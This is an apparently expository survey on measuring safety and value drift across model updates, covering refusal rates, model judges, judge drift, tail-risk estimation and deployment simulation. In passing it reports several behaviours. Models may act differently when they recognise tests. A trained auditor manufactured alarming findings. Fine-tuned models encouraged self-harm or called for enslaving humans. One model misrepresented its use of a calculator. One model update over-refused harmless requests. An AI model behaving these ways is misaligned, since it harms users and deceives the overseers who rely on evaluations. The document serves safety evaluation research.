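For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI switched to *safe completions*, which Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe. During training, each reply to a safety-related request gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

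*r* = *h* × *s*.

A reply that seriously violates the safety policy has *s* = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A flat refusal is safe but gets little reward because *h* is low. To get a high reward on a risky request, the model has to help as far as the policy allows, or decline and suggest a useful alternative. Many replies that used to be flat refusals therefore become partial answers, so the number of flat refusals should fall even if the model gives out no more dangerous information than before.

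To isolate the effect, Yuan and colleagues trained two models that differed only in the kind of safety training. Human reviewers then compared the two models' replies to real ChatGPT prompts about illicit behavior, without knowing which model had produced each reply.

- **Safety:** Reviewers rated 87% of replies safe after refusal training and 90% after safe-completion training.
- **Severity:** The share of replies they rated clearly unsafe, the worst of four grades, was 33% lower with safe completions. A model that graded the unsafe replies on a larger set of prompts also found that fewer of them could do moderate or serious harm.
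- **Helpfulness:** Reviewers found the safe-completion model's reply more helpful in 53% of pairs and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. The rest were ties.

The exception was openly malicious requests about illicit behavior, where automatic grading found slightly more unsafe replies from the safe-completion model. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably less severe. OpenAI was testing its own method, but the reviewers judged the replies without seeing the company's policy, which makes the overall result more convincing.

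OpenAI changed its policy as well as the form of its refusals. For example, a model may now give a broad overview of how car thieves operate, where the old policy called for a refusal. This is value drift because it changes what the model permits. A refusal rate mixes this real change with the switch from curt refusals to partial answers.

The counting method can change the direction of the result. GPT-5's reply to the pyrotechnics question begins with "Sorry" and declines to give detailed instructions, then points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist. A phrase list would count this reply as a refusal, while a judge might call it partial help. Because o3 had answered that version of the question in full, the phrase list would record an increase in refusals from o3 to GPT-5.

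Fewer refusals can also accompany more harm. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) gave successive models the same 726 prompts, which experienced testers had written to elicit harmful replies. GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4o, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but both newer models produced harmful content more often. This does not contradict OpenAI's results, since Ford and colleagues compared GPT-5 with a different predecessor and used adversarial prompts. But we can't tell from a fall in GPT-5's refusals alone whether the model became more or less harmful.

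### Science agents that refuse less

A refusal rate can also fall when the model stays the same. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, compared models on their own with the same models inside a *harness*, software that gives a model instructions and tools and can call it repeatedly. They sent each of 50 harmful chemistry requests three times, with no jailbreak. They counted refusals by matching replies against a list of phrases, and three judges decided whether each reply gave harmful help. The table shows the results for two models and a harness called DrugAgent.

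| System | Refusals | Harmful success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna alone | 46.0% | 2.7% |
| GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent | 8.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 98.7% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent | 18.7% | 50.0% |

The harness sharply reduced refusals in both models, by 37 points for GPT-6-Luna and by more for GPT-5.2. Even the smaller fall would alarm most evaluators. Harmful success stayed low for GPT-6-Luna but rose to half of all replies for GPT-5.2.

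GPT-6-Luna's low rate of harmful success does not prove that it was being careful, because some of its replies may have been incomplete or chemically wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that technical errors are unlikely to keep preventing harm as models improve. An evaluator would have to read the replies that were neither refusals nor harmful successes to find out whether they reflected caution or error.

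### Refusal rates as an alarm

Refusal rates are most useful as a quick way to detect sudden changes. An unexpected drop in refusals of harmful requests is worth investigating promptly, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. If a model unexpectedly starts refusing more harmless requests, the cause can be a clumsy safety update like the one in Claude Opus 4.7.

The alarm works best when the evaluator compares the two versions request by request. If nothing has changed, chance should produce about as many new refusals as new answers. Weidener and colleagues matched 703 trials across Claude versions. Between Opus 4.5 and 4.6, three trials changed from an answer to a refusal and three changed the other way. Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 changed to a refusal and one changed to an answer. Repeated trials of one prompt are not independent, but the result is just as clear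 when counted by prompt. Opus 4.7 usually refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, and no prompt changed the other way.

Comparing the old and new versions' responses to the same requests reveals changes that cancel out in the overall refusal rate. If an update makes a model refuse 10 requests it used to answer and answer 10 it used to refuse, the refusal rate stays the same, but the comparison shows 20 changes. Running the old version twice on the same requests shows how many changes to expect by chance.

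Everything else about the test has to stay fixed, including the counting method, the access channel and the *system prompt* (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message). When Weidener and colleagues tried different system prompts on a smaller set of requests, the refusal rates of three non-Anthropic models varied by 27 to 87 percentage points, which is more than most updates would change them.

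When the refusal rate changes, the evaluator should check the replies that are not refusals for harmful content and read some of the new refusals to see whether they make sense. The evaluator learns much less from a steady rate. The rate did not change when GPT-3.5 changed a quarter of its opinions, and it would not change under update B. For a model like Opus 4.6, which already refused every dual-use prompt, the rate on those prompts can't rise. A steady rate is reassuring only about the kinds of request in the battery, asked in the same way.

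## Scores from model judges with written rubrics

A refusal rate counts only one kind of decision, so to measure traits such as deception or even-handedness, evaluators usually have a language model, called the *model judge*, score each reply against a written rubric. This works for almost any trait that someone can describe in a sentence, and Kaplan calls it the dominant way to test a model's behavior from outside. But the score also depends on the rubric and the judge, so changing either one can look like drift in the model or hide real drift.

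### From scenario to average score

Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, runs test conversations and scores them with a model judge. The evaluator supplies *seed instructions*, each describing a situation to put the tested model in. A second model, the *auditor*, plays the users and simulates the tools over many turns. The judge then reads the transcript and scores it on each dimension of the rubric, and the evaluator averages each dimension's scores across transcripts.

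The rubric can be very short. Anthropic's *Scorers*, which documents earlier versions of Petri, defines a dimension as a name with a written description and sets the default maximum score at 10. The default dimensions in Anthropic's *Scorer* include "concerning", for concretely dangerous acts, and "needs attention", for anything that deserves a second look. Users can write their own, and Anthropic's *Customize judge* gives the example "Rate deceptive behavior across the interaction". This example doesn't specify whether one clear lie is worse than ten evasive answers. Judges could reasonably disagree, so results from a short rubric depend heavily on which judge applied it.

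Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) ran each tested model through 181 seeds with two auditors, giving 362 transcripts per model. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1) scored every transcript from 0 to 1 on each dimension. Anthropic advises reading these scores mainly as comparisons between models, because the absolute level depends on how many seeds give a model the chance to misbehave. If only 10 of the 181 seeds offer a chance to help with a crime, a model that helps every time would still average less than 0.06.

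Changing the seeds can also look like drift. Version 2.0 added 70 new seeds and rewrote old ones to look less like tests. Scores for drastic actions that nobody had asked for then fell for several models, although the models had not changed. The researchers read the transcripts and found that the opportunities for such actions now came later and amid mundane material, so some models missed them. Anyone who updates the seeds therefore has to run the old version of the model on the new seeds before comparing it with the next version.

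Even with fixed seeds, two versions of a model don't have the same conversations, because the auditor reacts to what each version writes. An early difference in tone can lead to a different request ten turns later. A fixed list of questions, like Kaplan's, avoids this but doesn't test how a model behaves in a long exchange.

Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. It has since handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, so that outsiders will see the results as neutral. The latest version, Petri 3.0, has an add-on that can test a model with the system prompt and surrounding software it has in real use. It also integrates Bloom, Anthropic's other open auditing tool, which examines a few chosen behaviors in much more depth. To track drift, an evaluator could use Petri to look for changes across many dimensions and then Bloom to investigate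 one of them. According to Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results*, a completed audit saves the full transcripts with the judge's scores. The transcripts are worth keeping because the evaluator can use them to score the same behavior again later.

### Updates A and B under two rubrics

Suppose a judge scores the replies in the privacy example from 1 to 7 on two rubrics. On the first, which measures even-handedness, a reply scores 7 if it takes neither side and 3 if it takes a side. On the second, which measures how well the model protects privacy, a reply scores 7 if it favors privacy, 4 if it takes neither side and 1 if it favors public safety. The original model's average score for even-handedness is 0.3 × 7 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.2.

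| Version | Even-handedness | Protecting privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| After update A | 5.0 | 4.9 |
| After update B | 4.2 | 4.3 |

Update A counts as an improvement under the first rubric and a decline under the second, and both scores are correct. A company that wants its chatbot to stay out of political arguments would welcome A, while a privacy organization would object to it. Unlike a divergence, a rubric score rates the change as good or bad by the standards of whoever wrote the rubric.

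Update B leaves the even-handedness score at 4.2 because the replies that switched sides are still one-sided. But as a set, B's replies are arguably more balanced than the original's, since they split 40 to 30 between privacy and safety instead of 60 to 10. A judge that reads one reply at a time can't detect this, so the evaluator would have to show it many replies at once or go back to counting stances.

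On the privacy rubric, the drops of 0.6 and 1.2 are three times the Wasserstein distances of 0.2 and 0.4, because the rubric deducts three points for each step away from privacy. The two measures agree here only because every reply that moved went in the same direction. Moves in opposite directions would cancel out in the average score.

With 100 replies per version, the standard error of a difference between two of these averages is about 0.3, so the drop under A is only about twice its standard error and the drop under B is nearly four times its standard error.

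### Checking a judge against people

The judge in the example makes no mistakes. Evaluators find out how often a real judge does by comparing its labels with a person's. Kaplan did this for a classifier, a judge that sorts replies into categories such as "declines extra power" and "seeks it". Kaplan labeled 20 replies, and an AI assistant labeled 60, including those 20. Neither saw the classifier's labels. The classifier agreed with these reviewers 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position. In a separate check on harmful requests, it agreed on 71 of 72 replies. These are good results, but the samples were small, and most of the first had no human label.

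A high agreement rate can also hide errors that all go in the same direction. Kaplan used the same classifier on medical answers whose quality was already known. It labeled every correct answer safe but identified only 77% of the harmful ones.

Averaging scores from three companies' models, as Anthropic did, reduces the effect of any one judge's quirks. But the judges may share a bias that averaging won't remove, so using several judges is not a substitute for human labels.

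Checking a judge against human ratings only at the start may not be enough. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) point out in *PromptOps* that an unchanged judge can lose its agreement with people when the replies it scores change. They studied online shopping conversations that people had rated for bias, toxicity and personalization. Revising the judge's prompt using new human ratings restored some of its accuracy, but no revision method or schedule worked best in every case. For drift tracking, people should therefore label some replies from the new version too. A revised prompt amounts to a new judge, so the evaluator would have to score the old replies again.

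### When a judge's errors cancel

Judges are often less capable than the models they score, especially when only the model has just been updated. Kaplan argues that this matters little for detecting drift, because the evaluator needs to know whether a model's scores changed, not the true score of each reply. The judge has to understand the rubric well enough to apply it, but if it makes the same errors before and after the update, they cancel when the evaluator subtracts one average from the other. For example, a judge that scores every reply half a point too high will still measure the difference correctly.

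With yes-or-no labels, the errors cancel only partly. Suppose the judge flags a share *s* of the harmful replies and, by mistake, a share *f* of the harmless ones. If the true rate of harmful replies rises from *p* to *p′*, the measured rise is

(*s* − *f*) × (*p′* − *p*).

Kaplan's classifier had *s* = 0.77 and *f* = 0 on the medical answers. A true rise from 10% to 30% would appear as a rise from 7.7% to 23.1%, or about 15 points instead of 20. Constant errors like these make real drift look smaller but don't produce false drift. If *s* equals *f*, the judge flags harmful and harmless replies at the same rate, so the measured change is always zero.

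Kaplan acknowledges that the scores will miss a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots, or a change in a trait that no question covers. A more serious limit, in Kaplan's view, is that a model may recognize the test and behave differently because of it. Even an excellent judge would then be scoring unrepresentative replies.

The argument also fails when the update changes something the judge is biased about. Suppose a judge gives long replies an extra half point, and an update raises the share of long replies from 20% to 80% without changing the model's values. The average score rises by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. If the same thing happened during update A, the rise would cancel half of the drop on the privacy rubric.

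Kaplan supports the cancellation argument with the repeat runs of unchanged models, which differed only by chance. But these runs can't show that the errors cancel after an update, because two samples from one model have the same typical length and tone. Kaplan's comparison of models fine-tuned on harmful and on correct advice guards better against errors caused by style, because the effects of any style change that both kinds of training cause should cancel. Outsiders who test a company's update don't have a matched model to compare it with.

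### Biases in current judges

How much this matters depends on which biases judges still have. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated tests of 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fit a trend to each effect and estimated how much of the original effect remained. Judges' preference for longer answers had weakened but not vanished. Their preference for their own answers had grown stronger, one of only three of the 50 effects to do so. Their preference for AI-written abstracts over human-written ones had disappeared, and the trend pointed slightly the other way.

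Other work also suggests that length bias is now a minor problem. Norman (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reports a very small length bias across a large set of judges, but used only one rubric, which asked judges to pick the better of two replies. The result could differ when judges score replies one at a time.

The evidence on self-preference is harder to interpret, because a judge that can't answer a question itself may pick a wrong answer no matter who wrote it. If that answer happens to be its own, the error looks like favoritism. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answers with how often it votes for another model's. Across 37,448 queries, only 51% of the original findings of self-preference remained statistically significant, so some of the reported bias is probably ordinary error on hard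 questions. However, the correction requires questions with known answers, and most questions about values don't have them.

Model judges can also favor their own model family, a related bias that may be weaker. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, had models with different trained characters score the same stories, and they favored stories from their own family only slightly.

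If the old version, the new version and the judge all belong to one family, any bias toward that family should raise both scores and mostly cancel out. The bias becomes a problem when a product switches to another company's model under the same name, or when developers train an update on text generated by models in the judge's family. The safest choice is a judge unrelated to either version. Kaplan says the classifier was unrelated to the models it scored, but it and one of the two models were both Llama models. This probably did little harm, since each comparison was between versions of the same model, and DeepSeek, a judge from another family, mostly found the same changes.

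Judges also respond to labels that give a text's age or source. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges favored texts labeled as new over texts labeled as old, and texts attributed to experts over those attributed to language models. The judges almost never mentioned these labels in their written explanations, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the bias. A preference for "new" is a particular problem for drift tracking because it would make updates look like improvements. Evaluators can avoid it by removing version names and dates and giving the judge old and new replies in random order.

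A judge is even less reliable if developers have trained a model to get high scores from it. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) rewarded an auditor with a score derived from Petri, and the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings.

### Replacing the judge

Garg also found that a judge's trained character shifts the scores it gives to identical stories. Since a judge is a language model, an update can change its standards too. The cancellation argument holds only if the same judge scores both sides of the comparison, but companies retire old models, and evaluators often want to switch to a better judge.

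Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured what happens to the scores. They took 348 machine learning research proposals, kept them fixed, and had an older and a newer version of three open models score them. They describe a judge version's score for a proposal *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*).

Here *z*(*x*) holds the judge's assessments on criteria such as soundness and novelty, *w* the weight it gives each one, and *b* its overall leniency. The function *g* turns the result into a score on the scale. A new version can differ in three ways, and each needs a different response:

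- **Origin:** If only *b* changes, every proposal moves up or down together and their order stays the same. The evaluator can convert old scores to the new scale with a formula.
- **Order:** If the weights change, some proposals overtake others. No formula can convert the old scores, because two proposals that used to score the same may now score differently. The evaluator has to score the old material again.
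- **Resolution:** If *g* flattens, nearly everything gets the same score. Neither a formula nor rescoring helps, so the evaluator shouldn't use the new judge in this form.

The table shows the results for the main pool of proposals, which excludes 48 that Zhang and Yang set aside as a reference set. Shifts are measured in standard deviations (SD) of the scores.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score | Rank correlation (τ) | Pairs tied | Turnover in the top 30% |
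|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 0.61 | 18% | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter | 0.51 | 26% | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 0.18 | 86% | 59% |

Zhang and Yang class the Qwen change as mainly a change of origin. This slightly understates it, since more than a third of the top proposals changed, though some would change even if the same judge scored them twice. A shift of this size matters for drift tracking. On the privacy rubric, the original model's scores have a standard deviation of about 2 points, so a judge that became 0.33 SD more lenient would add about 0.7 points. An evaluator who switched judges at the same time as update A would record a score of about 5.6 instead of 4.9, slightly above the original's 5.5, and would conclude that the model had not declined on privacy.

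The Gemma shift could be due to chance. It was larger, at 0.30 SD, on the reference set, which included proposals chosen for being clearly sound or clearly flawed. A correction based on that set would have been too large for the main pool. There, the new Gemma was stricter on proposals at some levels of quality and more lenient at others, and an average over a mixed pool partly hides this kind of change.

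The Mistral result is the most worrying because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. If a judge did this to a model's replies, its scores would show almost no drift after any update, and the steady average would look reassuring. The new Mistral could still read the proposals critically. It wrote specific comments on each one, and when Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed when it had to turn its assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt restored part of the spread, and the same judge could still tell good from bad when it scored code reviews. An evaluator should therefore test a new judge on the actual task and check the spread of its scores as well as their average.

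The newer versions of two of these three judges were more lenient on average. The differences did not arise because the newer models knew more, since giving both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal barely narrowed the gap between versions. Converting old scores to new ones with a single formula corrected the average but removed less than 8% of the disagreement about individual proposals.

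Upgrading a judge doesn't necessarily make it more accurate, either. An earlier audit, *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, 2026), compared Qwen3 judges of increasing size and successive releases of a commercial model, MiniMax. Only the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next reliably improved accuracy.

Zhang and Yang recommend a trial of about 200 judge calls before replacing a judge. The evaluator has the old and new judges score a reference set, then checks first whether the new scores have collapsed onto a few values, and second whether the order changed more than it does when the same judge scores the set twice. If neither has happened, only the origin of the scale can have moved. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these checks after seeing much of their data, so their original three pairs of judges are a weak test of the procedure. It also correctly diagnosed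 two later pairs of commercial models.

### Telling a drifting judge from a drifting model

A planned replacement gives the evaluator time to test the new judge, but a judge behind an API can change without notice. If a team scores its product every day and the average suddenly drops, either the product got worse or the judge got stricter.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product with an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of replies that people have already scored. The current judge scores the anchor replies at regular intervals, mixed in with new replies. The monitor tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores on the anchor set. Because the anchor replies never change, a change in the product can't affect this gap. If the gap changes by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

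Testing for this every time a score comes in increases the risk of a false alarm. A standard test with a 5% error rate has a new chance of raising one at each step, and over a long enough period it probably will. When Li repeated such a test over a rolling window, a common practice, it raised false alarms in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the gap has moved from its starting value. The monitor begins with a stake of 1. If nothing has changed, the bets break even on average, and the probability that the stake reaches 1/α is at most α, however long the monitoring continues. The monitor bets separately on the judge becoming more lenient and stricter, which doubles the threshold. With one rubric and α = 5%, it raises an alarm when either stake reaches 40.

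A second monitor of the same kind tracks the scores of new replies. If only this monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of replies after the second monitor does, the verdict is that the judge changed. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the scores of new replies, which may set off the second monitor first.

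Li tested this on two real changes of judge. In the first, a newer and slightly more lenient Gemini model replaced the old one, and the monitor attributed the change in scores to the judge in all 60 runs. In the second, a stricter scoring prompt lowered all the scores and set off the product monitor as well. With a waiting period of 300 replies, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs. It did so in all 240 runs on a second dataset, made up of text summaries, where the stricter prompt changed the scores more.

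When both alarms go off close together, the verdict is always "judge", even if the product changed too. Li reasons that scores from a changed judge are no longer evidence about the product. To find out whether the product had also changed, the team would then have to restore the old judge or use the new one to rescore replies from before and after the alarm.

Anchors also can't reveal a bias the judge had from the start. If the judge has always favored long replies and an update makes the model's replies longer, scores for new replies will rise while scores for the anchors stay the same. The method would count this as a change in the product. The replies did change, but the model's values may not have changed. To detect the bias, people have to score some of the new replies and compare the judge's errors on them with its errors on the anchors.

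## Average behavior and rare severe behavior

Evaluators usually average a judge's scores, and the average describes how a model typically behaves. A model that talks to millions of people can have an excellent average and still do serious harm in a tiny share of conversations. An update can raise the average while making that share larger.

In an invented example, a judge uses a scale from 1 to 10 to score 10,000 conversations with each of two versions of an AI system. A conversation with a severe failure, such as encouraging a user to attempt suicide, scores 1. One with a minor failure scores 5, and all others score 8 or more.

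| | Original | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Severe failures | 1 | 5 |
| Minor failures | 200 | 100 |
| Other conversations | 9,799 | 9,895 |
| Average score | 8.9 | 9.1 |

A severe failure scores about 8 points less than a typical conversation, so the four extra ones lower the average by only 4 × 8 / 10,000 = 0.003. It would take about 250 extra severe failures to cancel the gain of 0.2. On a service with a million conversations a day, the update raises the number of severe failures from 100 to 500 a day. (Averaging across several dimensions of value can hide a decline in one of them in the same way.)

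### Four tail metrics

The *tail* is the small share of conversations in which the model behaves worst. Evaluators can measure it in four ways, and each involves a choice that can reverse the result.

The *rate above a severity threshold* is the share of conversations with a failure at or above a chosen severity. The rate rises from 0.01% to 0.05% if only severe failures count, but falls from 2.01% to 1.05% if minor failures count too.

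The *worst case over a battery* is the single worst result, which is 1 for both versions here and so shows no change. It also depends heavily on luck and on the number of conversations. In a battery of 1,000 conversations, the chance of at least one severe failure is about 10% for the original and 39% for the update.

The *average of the worst few percent* uses more of the data, but the percentage has to be close to the rate of the failures that matter. The average for the worst 2% of conversations improves from 5.0 to 6.3 because the drop in minor failures outweighs the rise in severe ones, while the average for the worst 0.1% falls from 4.6 to 3.0.

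The *severity-weighted rate* is the total weight of all failures divided by the number of conversations, with each kind of failure weighted by its severity. If a minor failure has a weight of 1, the update counts as worse only when a severe failure has a weight above 25.

A collection of public complaints about AI agents shows how much severity weights matter. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents. A language model rated 3.4% of them as severe (irreversible or critical harm), 17.1% as significant, 38.1% as minor and 40.7% as negligible. With weights of 3, 2, 1 and 0, severe incidents make up 12% of the weighted total. With weights of 100, 10, 1 and 0, they make up 62%. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without a complaint, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

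### How many replies a rare rate requires

A test that finds no failures doesn't rule out a low failure rate, which can still mean many failures in deployment. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a rate of up to about 0.3% is still plausible. At a million conversations a day, that rate would mean 3,000 failures daily. An evaluator would need about 6,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one severe failure from the updated model in the example.

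Detecting a change takes more. To tell a rate *p* from a rate *p′*, each version needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *p′*(1 − *p′*)] / (*p′* − *p*)²

replies. With this many, the test has 80% power, meaning that it detects a real difference of that size four times in five, and it raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Telling 0.4% from 0.9% takes about 4,000 replies per version. Telling 0.01% from 0.05% takes about 29,000.

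These figures assume independent replies. If an evaluator collects *m* replies to each question, and replies to the same question have a correlation of ρ, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. With 20 replies per question and a correlation of 0.1, it rises from 4,000 to 11,600. This increase applies when the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about questions outside the battery, as evaluators usually do.

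Replies to the same question tend to fail together. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes models that encouraged users to harm themselves or declared that AI should enslave humans. The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment had surveyed experts beforehand, and the experts had not expected it, so a set of tests built around expected failures could easily have missed it. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Twenty replies therefore reveal more if each one answers a different question.

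Some common ways of handling the uncertainty make real changes easy to miss. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) ranks eight open models by how much misalignment fine-tuning causes in them, and treats two models as tied if their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Under that rule, a model with 13 failures in 4,000 replies would tie with one that had 27, although chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in 20. Testing the difference directly is a better way to compare two versions.

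In the same benchmark, fine-tuning made all eight models less coherent. Where coherence dropped sharply, the misalignment score came from a smaller and possibly skewed set of replies. An evaluator who discards incoherent replies should report how many each version produced.

A judge's false alarms also matter much more when measuring the rate of rare failures than when measuring an average. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will flag about 11 of the 10,000 conversations in the example before the update and 15 after it, and about ten in each batch will be false alarms. People can read the few conversations that are flagged, but failures the judge missed are much harder to find. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore treats the cheating rates found by its automated monitor as lower bounds.

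### Rates too low to count directly

When failures are this rare, one reply per question gives little information about a model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. The share rose from 1.0% to 27% for Phi-4 and from 0.3% to 18% for Olmo-3-7B.

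With so many samples, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests, even if every reply were harmless. The judge can't have erred that often on Olmo's replies, but some of the increase for the other models may still be false alarms.

Sampling 10,000 replies per request is too expensive for routine use, so Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that fails more often, and sample from that version. Each harmful reply *x* then counts for

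*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the original model would write it and *q*(*x*) the probability under the unsafe version. Suppose 50 of 500 replies from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model was 1,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated failure rate of the original is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

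However, this method requires the model's files and a suitable unsafe version of the model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for an unsafe version in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift the sampling budget toward half-written replies that seem more likely to end in a failure.

A precise rate of harmful replies to one question may be a poor guide to the rate for other questions. Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful reply to "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?" was below one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rewordings. An evaluator therefore has to estimate how risk varies across questions as well as across replies.

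### Forecasting the tail at a larger scale

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the variation across queries to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to find. It starts with each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance that a single reply shows the unwanted behavior. A query with a probability of 1% will usually look safe when asked once, so the probability is more informative than a single result of "no failure".

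The forecast uses only the most dangerous queries in the test. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*. For many distributions, extreme value theory (the statistics of maximums) predicts that the far tail of such scores follows a simple pattern:

ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

*S*(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. The researchers fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores. In a deployment with *n* queries, the highest score should be close to the one that only 1 query in *n* exceeds. Setting *S* = 1/*n* gives

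ψ(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*.

For example, suppose the fitted line gives the worst query in 100 a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, and the formula predicts the same proportional change with every further tenfold increase in queries. The predicted probability is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷, or 1 in 460, for the worst query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

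To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. In 34% of cases the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

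Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because a model can compute that in a single pass. In a smaller experiment with sampled replies, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed 50%. Angell and colleagues have since used their own estimates of harmful replies in similar forecasts, with good results. But they forecast only from 30% of their queries to the other 70%, and rewordings of the same request could appear in both groups.

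The method assumes that people in deployment ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test. A new group of users, or attackers who adapt to the model, would break that assumption. A line through ten points can also change a lot with a different test set. When tracking drift, an error of up to a factor of ten would hide the fivefold rise in the example, unless using the same queries for both versions cancels much of it.

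A metric that tracks only the worst query can also miss risk spread thinly over many queries. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this *aggregate risk*, 1 − Π(1 − *pᵢ*), where *pᵢ* is the chance that query *i* elicits a failure.

### Targeted search and real traffic

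Testers can find severe failures faster by searching for them. They can write hostile prompts, optimize prompts with a program, or reuse prompts that made earlier models fail. The share of attempts that produce a failure, the *hit rate*, mostly reflects how the testers chose the prompts. Jones and colleagues point out that an optimizer can find failures too rare to ever occur in practice and miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place.

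*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compared hit rates with real usage at OpenAI. OpenAI's "challenging prompts" are real user prompts that had previously led to bad replies. The table shows how the rate of unsafe replies changed with four updates to the models' behavior in particular categories.

| Category and update | Challenging prompts | ChatGPT traffic, per 100,000 replies |
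|---|---|---|
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.8 → 4.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |

In two of these rows, the hit rate and the traffic rate moved in opposite directions. Of 13 changes of at least 1.5-fold in real traffic, results on the challenging prompts predicted the direction of only seven. A fixed conversion between the two rates wouldn't work either, because the hit rate was about 150 times the traffic rate for hate in GPT-5.4 but about 44 times for sexual content in GPT-5.2.

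OpenAI's alternative is *deployment simulation*. Williams and colleagues take past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, have the new model write the next reply, and use a model judge to look for misbehavior. The method predicted the right direction for 12 of the 13 changes. The median error in the predicted rates was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

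Some errors were much larger. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would engage in "calculator hacking" (using the browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search) 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming its rates would match GPT-5.2's, though they did better in most categories that changed substantially.

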